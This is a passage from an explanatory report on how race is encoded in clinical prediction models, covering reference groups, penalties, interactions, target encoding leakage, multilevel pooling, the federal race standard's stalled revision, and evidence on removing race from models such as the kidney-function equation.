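| One-hot, all three columns | 25.8% | 38.1% | 36.3% |

A dummy coefficient is the difference between a group and the reference group, so shrinking it brings their estimates closer together. With White mothers as the reference, the estimate for Black mothers falls by seven percentage points. The estimate for White mothers rises from 24.0% to 27.6%, because the unpenalized intercept keeps the predicted total at 59 low-weight births.

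With all three one-hot columns, the penalty pulls every group towards a common level instead. The three coefficients sum to zero, so the intercept is the simple average of the groups' log-odds. Dropping a column is unnecessary because the penalty leaves only one best solution.

The choice of reference group determines whether Black mothers or mothers in the "other" group appear to be at higher risk, and it changes who gets extra monitoring. At the 35% threshold for that monitoring, the clinic flags the "other" group under every version in the table except the one with White mothers as the reference.

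The penalty affects estimates for small groups the most, since they have the least data to offset it. Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses λ = 1 by default, which still lowers the estimate for Black mothers to about 40% when White is the reference category. With a thousand times as many births, a penalty of this size would hardly matter, but the error from label encoding still would.

### Letting other inputs act differently by group

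A race column adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in the group. Suppose the coefficient for Black mothers is 0.84 in a model that also uses age and smoking. If a White mother's predicted risk is 10%, a Black mother of the same age and smoking status has a predicted risk of 20%. If the White mother's is 50%, the Black mother's is 70%. Age and smoking have the same effect on the log-odds in every group.

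To let an input's effect vary, a developer adds interactions, which are columns that multiply each race column by that input. For a mother in group *r* with age *x*, the model becomes:

log-odds = *a* + *b*ᵣ + (*c* + *g*ᵣ) × *x*

In dummy encoding, *b*ᵣ and *g*ᵣ are zero for the reference group. The slope for age is therefore *c* in the reference group and *c* + *g*ᵣ in every other group *r*.

A model without interactions between race and other predictors can get a group's average risk right but its individual estimates wrong. Suppose half of the Black patients are under 65 with a true risk of 12%, and the older half have a true risk of 18%. If age has a stronger effect in the rest of the data, the model might predict 7% and 23%. The average is 15% either way, but a 10% threshold would miss all the younger patients.

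Kowal's *Regression with race-modifiers* analyses linked birth records, blood lead tests and reading scores for 27,638 fourth-grade students in North Carolina, of whom 58% were White, 36% Black and 6% Hispanic. One input was racial isolation, a measure of how segregated Black residents are from other groups. In a linear regression without interactions, a one-unit rise in isolation lowered the standardised reading score by 0.042 for every student. With interactions, the drop was 0.070 for Black students and a statistically insignificant 0.013 for White students.

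Adding interactions can also reveal effects that cancel out. In a model with more inputs, fine-particle air pollution had no significant effect overall (p = 0.403) but had significant effects within racial groups.

Interactions between race and the other inputs are hard to estimate in small samples because they add many coefficients. With ten numeric inputs and four groups, they raise the number of coefficients from 14 to 44. Fitting a separate model for each group also requires 44 coefficients, and it prevents the estimates for small groups from using any data from large ones.

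### Kowal's alternative to a reference group

Kowal objects mainly to the reference group. With White students as the reference, the software prints their slope, −0.013, in a row labelled only as the effect of isolation. A reader could easily mistake it for the effect on all students and conclude that isolation hardly matters. Kowal cites a review of social science journals in which 92% of such tables used White as the reference group and fewer than half identified it.

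The other objection is that penalties shrink *g*ᵣ towards zero, which pulls the slope for Black students towards the slope for White students and hides the difference that the interaction was meant to detect.

Kowal proposes "abundance-based constraints", which measure every group from the average of all groups, weighted by size. If πᵣ is the share of people in group *r*, the constraints are:

sum over groups of πᵣ × *b*ᵣ = 0

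sum over groups of πᵣ × *g*ᵣ = 0

Dummy encoding fits the same formula with a weight of 1 for the reference group and 0 for the others. If the weights are instead the groups' shares of the birth data (0.51 for White, 0.14 for Black and 0.35 for other mothers), the intercept becomes −0.81 and the coefficients become −0.34, +0.50 and +0.29. Every group now has a coefficient, which is the difference between its log-odds and the average. The 0.50 for Black mothers matches the result of the SHAP calculation that combined the race columns.

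For the reading scores, the constraints give an average slope of −0.032 and a further −0.038 for Black students, for a total of −0.070, as above. The slope for Black students is the same as under dummy encoding, but the output now shows that isolation has an effect and that the effect for Black students is more than twice the average. After adjustment for lead, air pollution, family circumstances and other factors, the average slope was −0.020 and the slope for Black students was −0.040.

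Kowal's companion paper, *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024), proves that adding race interactions under these constraints leaves the average slope unchanged if the input varies equally within each group. Isolation did not meet this condition, since its standard deviation ranged from 0.69 among White students to 1.06 among Black students. Adding the interactions changed its slope by about a quarter, from −0.042 to −0.032, though the standard error stayed at 0.007. The theorem covers ordinary least squares, so it does not automatically apply to the logistic regressions common in medicine.

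Kowal notes that, without a penalty, the fitted values are identical under every such coding, so the constraints change only how the results look. Their value for a prediction model therefore depends on their effect under a penalty. Kowal tested this on 500 simulated datasets at each of two sizes, 250 and 10,000 cases. With both ridge and lasso (a penalty on absolute values, which can set coefficients to exactly zero), the constraints gave more accurate slopes and predictions than a reference group did. However, every group had the same true slope in these simulations, which favours a method that shrinks towards a common slope. The simulations do not show how well the constraints work when the true slopes differ.

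The size-weighted average can also be close to the reference group it replaces. If 90% of patients are White, the White slope has 90% of the weight in the average, so a penalty still pulls the slopes of small groups towards a value that is mostly the White slope. However, Kowal's method weakens the penalty for small groups by multiplying each coefficient's penalty by the standard deviation of its column. This standard deviation is 0.24 for a group with 6% of the students and 0.49 for one with 58%.

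Keeping all the one-hot columns is simpler, but it does not always avoid a reference group under the lasso. In most of Kowal's examples, the lasso quickly set one of the coefficients to zero. When that coefficient belonged to a group, the group became a reference without being labeled as one. In the birth data, it would be the "other" group, whose log-odds lie between those of the remaining two groups.

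### Small groups and "Other"

When each group has its own column, the estimate for a small group can depend on very few patients. If a group has five patients and none of them died, an unpenalised model with dummy columns predicts a risk of almost zero for every future patient in that group. Yet if the true risk were 20%, all five patients would still survive 33% of the time. A penalty or partial pooling prevents such extreme estimates. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the group has less data.

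Developers often merge small groups into "Other". Suppose 40 American Indian patients have a death rate of 25% and 160 Pacific Islander patients have a rate of 10%. The merged group has a rate of 13%, so the model predicts about half the true risk for American Indian patients. Checking the "Other" group would not reveal this error, because its predicted and observed rates are both 13%. At a hospital with the two group sizes reversed, the rate for "Other" would be 22%, and the model would underestimate it even though neither group's risk had changed.

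Analysts can undo a merge of categories made during modelling if the file keeps the original categories, but they cannot separate groups that the form recorded only as "Other".

### Patients who report several races

Label encoding can record only one race per patient, while one-hot columns can record several. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal data in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The latest revision (OMB, 2024) lists seven minimum categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians) and American Indian (including Alaska Natives).

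People answer a single question by selecting all the categories that apply, which allows 127 different answers. OMB describes three ways to present these answers in statistics, and each corresponds to a way of encoding them as columns.

| Presentation in the standard | Columns in a model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each group "alone or in combination" | Seven columns, with a 1 for every race reported | Assumes that the effects add up |
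| Frequent combinations listed separately | One column for each single race and common combination | Many small groups |
| One "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group | Eight columns | Hides who is in the group |

When a patient's row has a one for each race reported, the model adds the coefficients for all of those races to the patient's log-odds. If two groups have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.9, the total for a patient in both is 1.7, which multiplies the odds by 5.5. The data may contain too few such patients to show whether this combined effect is accurate.

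Leaving out a reference column also makes some patients indistinguishable. Without the White column, a patient who reports White and Black has the same row as one who reports only Black. Once enough patients report several races, the columns no longer add up to 1 in every row, so a regression can keep all seven columns. The intercept then depends heavily on the patients with more than one race, and a mild penalty helps to stabilize it.

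The standard's example of listing combinations has 20 categories, which would suit a national database better than a single hospital. A combined multiracial column is the most practical choice for many hospitals, but OMB warns that over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, could be counted there instead of in those groups. OMB tells agencies to use this presentation only alongside one of the others. A developer can similarly use the combined column in the model and keep the full answers to check the model's errors.

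### The federal standard in late 2026

The 2024 federal standard for race and ethnicity data is formally in force, but its adoption has stalled. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the standard to 1977, when it had four racial categories and classified Hispanic origin separately. A 1997 revision put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in separate categories. The 2024 revision combined race and ethnicity in one question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. As Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains, many Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African people had been choosing "some other race" in federal surveys.

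In September 2025, OMB (2025) said the revisions "continue to be in effect" but postponed two deadlines. The new deadline for full compliance is 28 September 2029, six months later than before, according to the law firm Ogletree. That December, Michigan Public (2025) quoted an official as saying that the delay gave agencies time to implement the changes "while we review". OMB (2026) then gave agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo.

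A separate proposal goes much further and would bar questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and later ones. The Census Bureau published it as a proposed rule on 10 September 2026, as Grossi (2026) reports in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. The rule was not final in November 2026, and NPR expects legal challenges (*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026).

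The proposal does not cover hospital records, but researchers need census counts to calculate death rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 520,000 White and 85,000 Black Americans in 2023. The death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans, but the counts alone make heart disease look like a worse problem for White Americans.

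Because the transition has stalled, developers will encounter both files that use the 1997 categories and files that use the 2024 categories for years. A patient of Lebanese origin is classified as "White" under the 1997 standard and as "Middle Eastern or North African" under the 2024 standard. A model trained on the 1997 categories has no column for the latter.

### When "unknown" needs its own column

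Some software gives a patient with a missing or unfamiliar race a zero in every column. The function *get_dummies* in pandas, a Python library for data tables, does this with missing values by default. In a dummy-encoded model, a row of zeros means the reference group. A mother with no recorded race would therefore get a predicted risk of 24% if White mothers are the reference group and 42% if Black mothers are. In the penalised model with all three one-hot columns, she would get the common level of about 33%, close to the overall rate of 31%.

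"Unknown" deserves its own column when three conditions hold:

- The training data include enough patients of unknown race to support an estimate.
- Race will be missing for similar reasons when the hospital uses the model.
- Staff do not fill in the field after the outcome, as may have happened in the cancer registry that Cheng and colleagues used.

The reasons for missing race can differ greatly between hospitals. A patient may decline to answer, a clerk may not ask, or the patient may be too ill to speak. In the last case, the column for missing race partly measures how sick the patient is, which can improve predictions at one hospital and worsen them at another where relatives supply the answer. OMB does not let federal agencies offer a "prefer not to respond" box, so a blank answer in federal data does not show whether the person refused. OMB does require agencies to record how they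 filled in missing answers in statistical surveys. A hospital that keeps similar records can tell whether the meaning of "unknown" has changed.

If the conditions do not hold, a developer can fill in missing race values from other data, as long as the method never averages codes. Either option is better than merging "unknown" with "Other", as in the preeclampsia model.

### A recipe for race columns

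1. Fix the list of categories before fitting the model. Include rules for several races, small groups and unknown race, and write down which federal standard or local form the list follows.
2. Without a penalty, leave out one column and name the reference group in every table of coefficients. With a ridge penalty, keep all the columns.
3. Store the list, the column order and the reference group in the same file as the model, and never rebuild the columns from a new hospital's data.
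4. Set a rule for categories that the list does not contain. The software should stop with an error or apply a written mapping, such as counting "Middle Eastern or North African" as White if the training data did so. It should never produce a row of zeros without a warning.

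## Target encoding, pooling and learned representations

One-hot columns suit five or six racial groups of reasonable size. They work less well when a hospital records race in dozens of categories, or when a developer wants a separate estimate for every combination of race, sex and age, because many of the columns then represent only a handful of patients each. The usual alternatives are target encoding, multilevel models and learned embeddings. Target encoding and multilevel models combine a small group's data with data from other patients, which makes the group's estimate more stable but can hide a real difference in risk.

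### Smoothing a group's outcome rate

The outcome rate of a small group is largely luck, so developers who use target encoding usually smooth it. If *k* of a group's *n* patients had the outcome, then:

encoded value = *w* × (*k*/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *m*)

The constant *m* sets the strength of the smoothing, which is equivalent to adding *m* imaginary patients to the group, with the outcome occurring among them at the overall rate. The table shows two groups, each with a death rate of 20%, in data where the overall rate is 10%.

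| Group size | Deaths | *m* | Weight on the group's own rate | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 33% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 98% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 400 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 71% | 17.1% |

The best *m* depends on how much the groups really differ. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, derives it from the overall rate *μ* and the variance *v* of the groups' true rates:

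*m* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*v* − 1

The invented death rates in the earlier table of encodings range from 7% to 11%, with a mean of 9% and a variance of 0.0002, so *m* should be about 400. A common default of 20 would suit groups whose rates had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation in the table. Five racial groups are too few to estimate the variance between groups well, so any choice of *m* for race is partly a guess.

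The formula also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its outcome rate. Hernández tested this on 23 real variables, including some from advertising click logs, and rejected the assumption for 21 of them. If small racial groups tend to have higher risks than large ones, the overall rate is the wrong value to pull their estimates towards. The overall rate is also close to the White rate when most patients are White.

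Smoothing helps most when a group is close to average. If the overall rate is 10% and *m* = 20, a group of 10 with a true death rate of 12% will typically have an observed rate that is off by about 10 percentage points and a smoothed rate that is off by about 4. If the group's true rate is 30%, both are typically off by about 14 points. The observed rate may be too high or too low, but the smoothed rate is almost always too low, so smoothing systematically underestimates risk for groups at unusually high risk.

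### What the number means

Like label encoding, target encoding turns race into a single number, but this number reflects the outcome rate in each group. In the data on 189 births, the unsmoothed values are 0.24 for White mothers, 0.42 for Black mothers and 0.37 for other mothers. A logistic model with this column as its only input predicts risks of 24.0%, 42.7% and 37.1%, all within half a percentage point of the observed rates. The predictions are this close because log-odds are nearly linear in the rate over this range.

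A single target-encoded column can fit poorly when the model includes other inputs. With any coefficient, these values make the log-odds gap between Black and White mothers 1.4 times the gap between mothers of other races and White mothers. When a dummy-encoded model also includes the mother's weight, the two gaps are 1.08 and 0.48, a ratio of 2.3, which the single column cannot match. Similarly, if a group has a high death rate only because its patients are old, the encoded value still ranks the group as high-risk, even though the model already accounts for age. Unlike dummy encoding, a single column also does not guarantee that average predicted risk equals the observed rate in every group.

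The outcome rate can carry past inequality into the model. *Enhancing Predictive Modeling in Emergency Departments* describes models trained on 439,247 emergency visits in Boston to predict hospital admission. The researchers replaced each of 34 race values with that group's unsmoothed admission rate. Staff decide whom to admit. If they admitted one group less often than others at the same severity, that group got a lower number, and the model would apply the pattern to new patients. A model using one-hot encoding would learn the same pattern from the same records. Target encoding also stores the pattern in the dataset, where a later project could reuse the column without noticing that it contains past admission rates.

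Adding race and mode of arrival raised the AUC of that study's gradient boosting model from 0.820 to 0.829 and its neural network's from 0.823 to 0.846. Race may have contributed little to these gains, since 51% of admitted patients had come by ambulance, compared with 23% of those sent home. The researchers gave no results by racial group.

Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) also used target encoding, in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*. They used data from 51,754 hospital stays in Southampton, UK, to predict how much support patients would need after leaving. They target-encoded the categorical inputs, and the patient details they used included ethnicity. The outcome was the last discharge route the clinical team registered, so it too reflects staff decisions as well as patients' needs.

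### The first direct study of encoding and fairness

To their knowledge, Mougan and colleagues were the first to study how the encoding of a protected attribute affects fairness. They compared one-hot encoding, target encoding and leaving the attribute out. They used logistic regression, a neural network and gradient boosting on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. They reported only logistic regression on Californian census data from 2014, where the task was to predict an income above $50,000.

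They regularised target encoding in two ways. One was smoothing, with values of *m* from 0 to 1,000,000. The other was adding random noise to the encoded values during training, so that the model could not rely on them too heavily.

Their theory distinguishes irreducible from reducible bias, and only reducible bias depends on group size. Reducible bias comes from the variance of a group's observed rate, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the group's size.

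Reducible bias can seriously harm a small group with little effect on overall accuracy. For example, suppose a group has a true risk of 40%, and a model uses group membership alone with a threshold of 50%. If the training data contain 10 people from the group, there is a one-in-six chance that at least six of them had the outcome. The model would then flag everyone in the group instead of no one, raising the group's true-positive rate from 0% to 100%. If the group makes up 1% of the population, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

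Mougan and colleagues also combined ethnicity and marital status into one variable with 46 categories. With logistic regression, the largest gap in true-positive rate between married White defendants and any other group was 0.26 under both one-hot and plain target encoding. The gap was 0.16 with regularised target encoding, the same as without the variable.

This match suggests why regularisation narrowed the gap. When *m* is a million, every category gets nearly the overall rate, so the model can no longer distinguish the groups. Increasing the smoothing therefore moves the model gradually from using the attribute to leaving it out. Mougan and colleagues concluded that one-hot encoding discriminates more than target encoding, but in this test the two did equally badly until they regularised the target encoding. They did not try stronger penalties on the one-hot columns, which would also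 have brought the groups' predictions closer together.

Increasing the noise added for regularisation lowered the AUC sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, who each made up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly for African American defendants, who made up 44%. Because the Asian and Native American groups were so small, their AUCs are uncertain.

Smoothing hardly changed the gradient boosting model. Mougan and colleagues suggest this is because changes that preserve the order of the values generally don't affect trees. But smoothing can change the order when groups differ in size. With *m* = 20 and an overall rate of 10%, a group of 10 with a rate of 30% gets the value 17%, below that of a group of 1,000 with a rate of 20%.

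These results may not carry over to medicine. A COMPAS flag counts against a defendant, but a clinical flag usually brings extra care, so a model that flags fewer people from a high-risk group could harm them. Mougan and colleagues did not measure calibration within groups, which would show whether smoothing had made a group's estimates too low. Searches found no clinical study that repeated their fairness comparison.

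### How outcomes leak into the inputs

Target encoding calculates an input from the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. If a category contains only one patient, its unsmoothed value is that patient's outcome. A model tested on the same patient then appears to predict an outcome that was already in its input.

Smith and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data, randomly assigning each of 20 to 400 people one of up to 200 categories and one of three outcomes. Because the categories were unrelated to the outcomes, no model could get an error rate below about 67% except by luck. They trained random forests, in which each tree uses a random sample containing about two-thirds of the people. Researchers often test each tree on the remaining third, the "out-of-bag" people, instead of setting people aside for a separate test.

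With alphabetical integer codes, the out-of-bag error was 67%, as it should be. When the software ordered the categories by outcome before drawing the samples, the out-of-bag error fell below 67%, and it fell further with more categories or fewer people. On separate test data, the error stayed at 67% except in the smallest samples. The forests had learned nothing useful. Their out-of-bag error fell because the out-of-bag people's outcomes had been used to create the codes. This leak also made the meaningless variable look important.

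*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake on 1,208 real datasets. Calculating target encoding from all the rows, including the test rows, raised the AUC by an average of 0.021. The same mistake with integer codes raised the AUC of logistic regression by only 0.0006, an advantage label encoding has because its codes don't use the outcomes.

When race is target-encoded, the leak is worst in small groups. One patient's outcome moves a group's unsmoothed rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000 and by 10 points in a group of 10. The leak therefore inflates the model's apparent performance mainly for the groups whose estimates are least reliable, and a fairness audit on the same data could miss the problem.

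Some developers use leave-one-out encoding, which calculates each patient's value from the outcomes of the other patients in the group. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid overfitting, but the value can still reveal the patient's own outcome. In a group of 10 with two deaths, each patient who died gets the value 1/9 and each survivor gets 2/9. A decision tree can separate them perfectly in training by learning that the lower value means death, but this rule is useless for new patients.

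A safer procedure keeps the test patients out of the encoding and works in blocks:

1. Set aside the test patients before calculating any rates.
2. Divide the training patients into five parts, and encode each part with rates from the other four.
3. Fit the model to these encoded values.
4. Recalculate the rates from all the training patients, and use them to encode the test patients and future patients. Give any new category the overall training rate.

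Cross-validation repeats the test on different parts of the data, so the developer must run all four steps again for each split. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning* describes encoding in five parts for 371 patients at a Chilean hospital, although race was not an input. CatBoost reduces the same leak by using only earlier patients to encode each patient.

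### Partial pooling in multilevel models

A multilevel model applies partial pooling while it fits the other inputs, so it needs no separate encoding step. For a patient in group *r* with age *x*:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × *x* + *u*ᵣ

The model gives each group its own adjustment *u*ᵣ, assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance *σ*² estimated from the data. If the groups barely differ after accounting for age, *σ*² is small and the model pulls their estimates close together. If they differ a lot, each group mostly keeps its own estimate.

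This is closely related to a ridge penalty on all the one-hot columns, with λ = 1/*σ*². The penalised model of the birth data with λ = 5 gives the same estimates as a multilevel model with *σ*² = 0.2, if the software reports the most probable adjustments. Fitting a multilevel model estimates the strength of the penalty from the data and can also show how uncertain each group's adjustment is.

Unlike target encoding, partial pooling separates a group's effect from the effects of age and other inputs. But it needs enough groups to estimate *σ*². Five racial groups provide only five adjustments, so the estimate may be far too small or too large.

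Combining race with sex or age produces more groups. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* covers MAIHDA, a method that researchers use to study health inequalities across such groups. Each combination, such as older Hispanic women, forms a "stratum" with its own adjustment. *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing* applies MAIHDA to women veterans in the United States, with three age groups, three racial or ethnic groups and two housing categories, for up to 18 strata.

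Researchers can also include the separate effects of race and sex in the model, which changes the value that estimates for small strata are pulled towards. Suppose White men have a risk of 10%, and being Black and being female each multiply the odds by 1.5. Black women would then have an expected risk of 20%, and a multilevel model with both effects would pull the estimate for a small stratum of Black women towards that value. Target encoding of the combined category would instead pull it towards the overall rate, which would be about 13% if 90% of patients were White and half of each racial group were women.

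Partial pooling still means choosing between two kinds of mistake. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study with 180 possible strata, recommends shrinkage because ordinary regression can produce false positives in small groups. A researcher describing inequality may reasonably want that protection, but in a clinical model the same shrinkage could conceal that a small stratum really is at high risk.

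The method also measures how much of the variation in an outcome lies between strata rather than between people in the same stratum, which *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* uses to describe how informative strata are about individuals. For a logistic model, the usual formula for this share is *σ*²/(*σ*² + 3.29), where *σ*² is the variance between strata, so a variance of 0.2 gives about 6%. The other 94% or so would be between patients in the same stratum, even if there were clear differences between strata.

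### Learned embeddings

A neural network can learn its own numbers for each category using an embedding, a table with one row per category. Each row holds a short list of numbers, called a vector. The network combines the vector for the patient's category with the other inputs to make a prediction, and training adjusts the vector along with the rest of the network. Integer race codes are harmless here because the network uses them only to look up rows.

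Mujahid and Penkova used embeddings in three transformer networks for their diabetes study. One network represented each category with 16 numbers, so the five race codes needed 80 numbers, whereas one-hot encoding in a logistic regression needs at most five coefficients. The extra flexibility did not clearly improve performance. The three networks had overall scores between 0.67 and 0.69, averaged across normal blood sugar, prediabetes and diabetes, compared with 0.70 for XGBoost.

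Embeddings are more useful for variables with thousands of categories, such as diagnoses, where the network can learn to give similar conditions similar vectors. A race variable with five groups has little such structure, and a network with one-hot inputs already learns separate weights for each group.

Small groups are still a problem because the vectors usually start as random numbers, and ten patients may not be enough to move them far. Training the same network twice could then give those patients different predicted risks. The numbers in a vector also have no fixed meaning, so a clinician can't read the effect of race from them as they could from a coefficient. To find that effect, the developer would have to change the race code for many patients, leave everything else the same and record how their predicted risks change.

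## Leaving race out of the model

The choice of encoding matters only if the model receives race as an input. Some researchers and medical societies want to remove race from clinical models, while others warn that removal can harm the patients it is meant to protect. Both sides generally accept that race is a social category, but they disagree about whether a model should use it as a proxy for unmeasured conditions.

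### The case for removal

Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, list three possible harms of using race in prediction. Using race treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are inborn, and may weaken patients' trust in doctors. Ladin and colleagues know of no direct evidence for the loss of trust.

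A race coefficient is also a crude substitute for living conditions. Suppose Black patients have more asthma attacks because more of them live in damp housing. The model raises the risk estimate for a Black patient in a dry home but not for a White patient in a damp one. Recording whether the home is damp would improve both estimates. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends asking whether such social data could supplement or replace race. It cites a study in which adding location, income, wealth, language and education improved predictions of in-hospital death for Black patients.

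Using race can also steer patients away from an option that might suit them. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues) describes a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its estimates were systematically higher for White women than for Black or Hispanic women, and critics suspected that doctors therefore advised women differently depending on their race. The developers later released a version without race that had similar overall accuracy, but they did not report its accuracy for each racial group.

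### The kidney-function equation

The best-known example of removing race from a clinical model is the equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate eGFR from a blood test, age and sex, and they used to include whether the patient was Black. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Label encoding did not contribute to the harm from this adjustment, because the race input had only two categories.

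According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to about 20. With the 2009 multiplier, a Black patient reached 20 only when the same blood test would have given a non-Black patient of the same age and sex an eGFR of 17.3. The multiplier could therefore delay the start of a Black patient's waiting time.

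The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, has required race-neutral calculations for new registrations since July 2022. This change did not help Black candidates already on the list. Since January 2023, hospitals have also had to restore lost waiting time to those candidates, a remedy that depends on recorded race. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data, a hospital must show that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with race in the equation but would have been 20 or lower without it.

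By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, which reports a study of 181,314 candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then levelled off.

OPTN (2024) compared outcomes before and after the switch to race-neutral calculations. Black candidates' probability of getting a transplant within a year of registering rose by 3.2 percentage points, and their share of all kidney transplants rose by 1.8 points. Deaths on the waiting list fell for every group, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

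*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients gained waiting time, while 104 did not because they lacked the necessary laboratory documents.

These results show that the old equation delayed care and that restoring waiting time helped, but not that the new equation is more accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* cites research in which omitting race made the equation underestimate kidney function in Black patients relative to White patients. A low estimate can speed up a transplant listing, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear.

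### How removal can misjudge risk

A model without race gives groups with different risks estimates that are too close together, unless its other inputs explain the difference. In the data on 189 births, a model with no inputs predicts a 31% risk of low birth weight for everyone, although the observed rate for Black mothers is 42%.

The colorectal cancer study tested this on 4,230 patients who had surgery in Southern California within Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. One model left race out, and another included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The table shows the results when a predicted risk of 5% or more leads to closer monitoring.

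| Group | Cancer returned | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | False-positive rate without race | False-positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

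Adding race lowered the share of missed recurrences in the three higher-risk groups and raised it among White patients, but the counts are small. The model with race caught roughly ten more recurrences across the three groups and missed roughly ten more among White patients. Among Black patients, it caught about one more.

Including race improved calibration for Black patients more clearly. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly, was 1.51 without race, meaning that the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. With race it was 1.09.

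Including race also led to more false alarms in the same three groups. The gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The researchers also calculated net benefit, in which 19 false alarms count as much as one missed recurrence at a 5% threshold. Adding race raised the net benefit for Asian and Hispanic patients but lowered it for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit than using either model. The paper correctly concludes that including race improved several measures of fairness, but its results don't show that every minority group was better off.

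*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* found that calibration was best for all groups when the model included race. Without race, the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others.

Race can also help a model account for poor data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than White participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9%, compared with 8.4%) and more said they didn't know. The absence of a reported family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black participant.

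A model without race gives family history the same weight for everyone. In such a model, Zink and colleagues found that a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer within ten years by 1.26. They then added a yes-or-no column for Black race and its interaction with family history. The factor became 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants, so reported family history carried almost no information for Black participants. Among participants who reported no family history, the odds for Black participants were 1.38 times those for White participants.

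Adding race barely changed the AUC for Black participants, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611. But the model without race had underestimated their risk, and adding race corrected much of that error. Black participants then made up 74% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, up from 66%. If doctors used that ranking to offer screening, removing race would lead them to offer it to fewer Black patients.

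### When race repeats past decisions

Better agreement with the data helps only if the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to train and test two neural networks that predicted whether a patient would be admitted. Only one network received race, as five one-hot columns. To isolate the effect of race, the researchers gave both networks the same starting weights for their shared inputs and the same order of training data. They averaged the results of 50 training runs.

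The AUC hardly changed, but the average predicted probability of admission changed in every group.

| Group | Patients admitted | Change in average prediction when race was added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 |

The paper's abstract reports smaller drops of 1.5 points for Black patients and 3.0 points for Hispanic patients. These figures come from a second test, in which the researchers duplicated patients at random until all five groups were the same size. When they shuffled the race labels in that test, no group's average changed by more than 0.8 points.

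The abstract also calls the original changes for White, Black and Hispanic patients "large", based on effect sizes of 1.00 or more. An effect size is the change divided by a standard deviation, so a value of 1.00 for a change of 1.9 points implies a standard deviation of 1.9 points, far less than the differences in risk between emergency patients. A "large" effect size is therefore weak evidence that the change matters clinically.

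The true-positive rate fell for Black and Hispanic patients, so the researchers warn of missed or delayed admissions, but false alarms fell too. Among the 25,073 test visits by Black patients, the network with race flagged about 735 fewer visits that ended in admission and about 774 fewer that ended in discharge than the network without race, so it matched the actual decisions slightly better.

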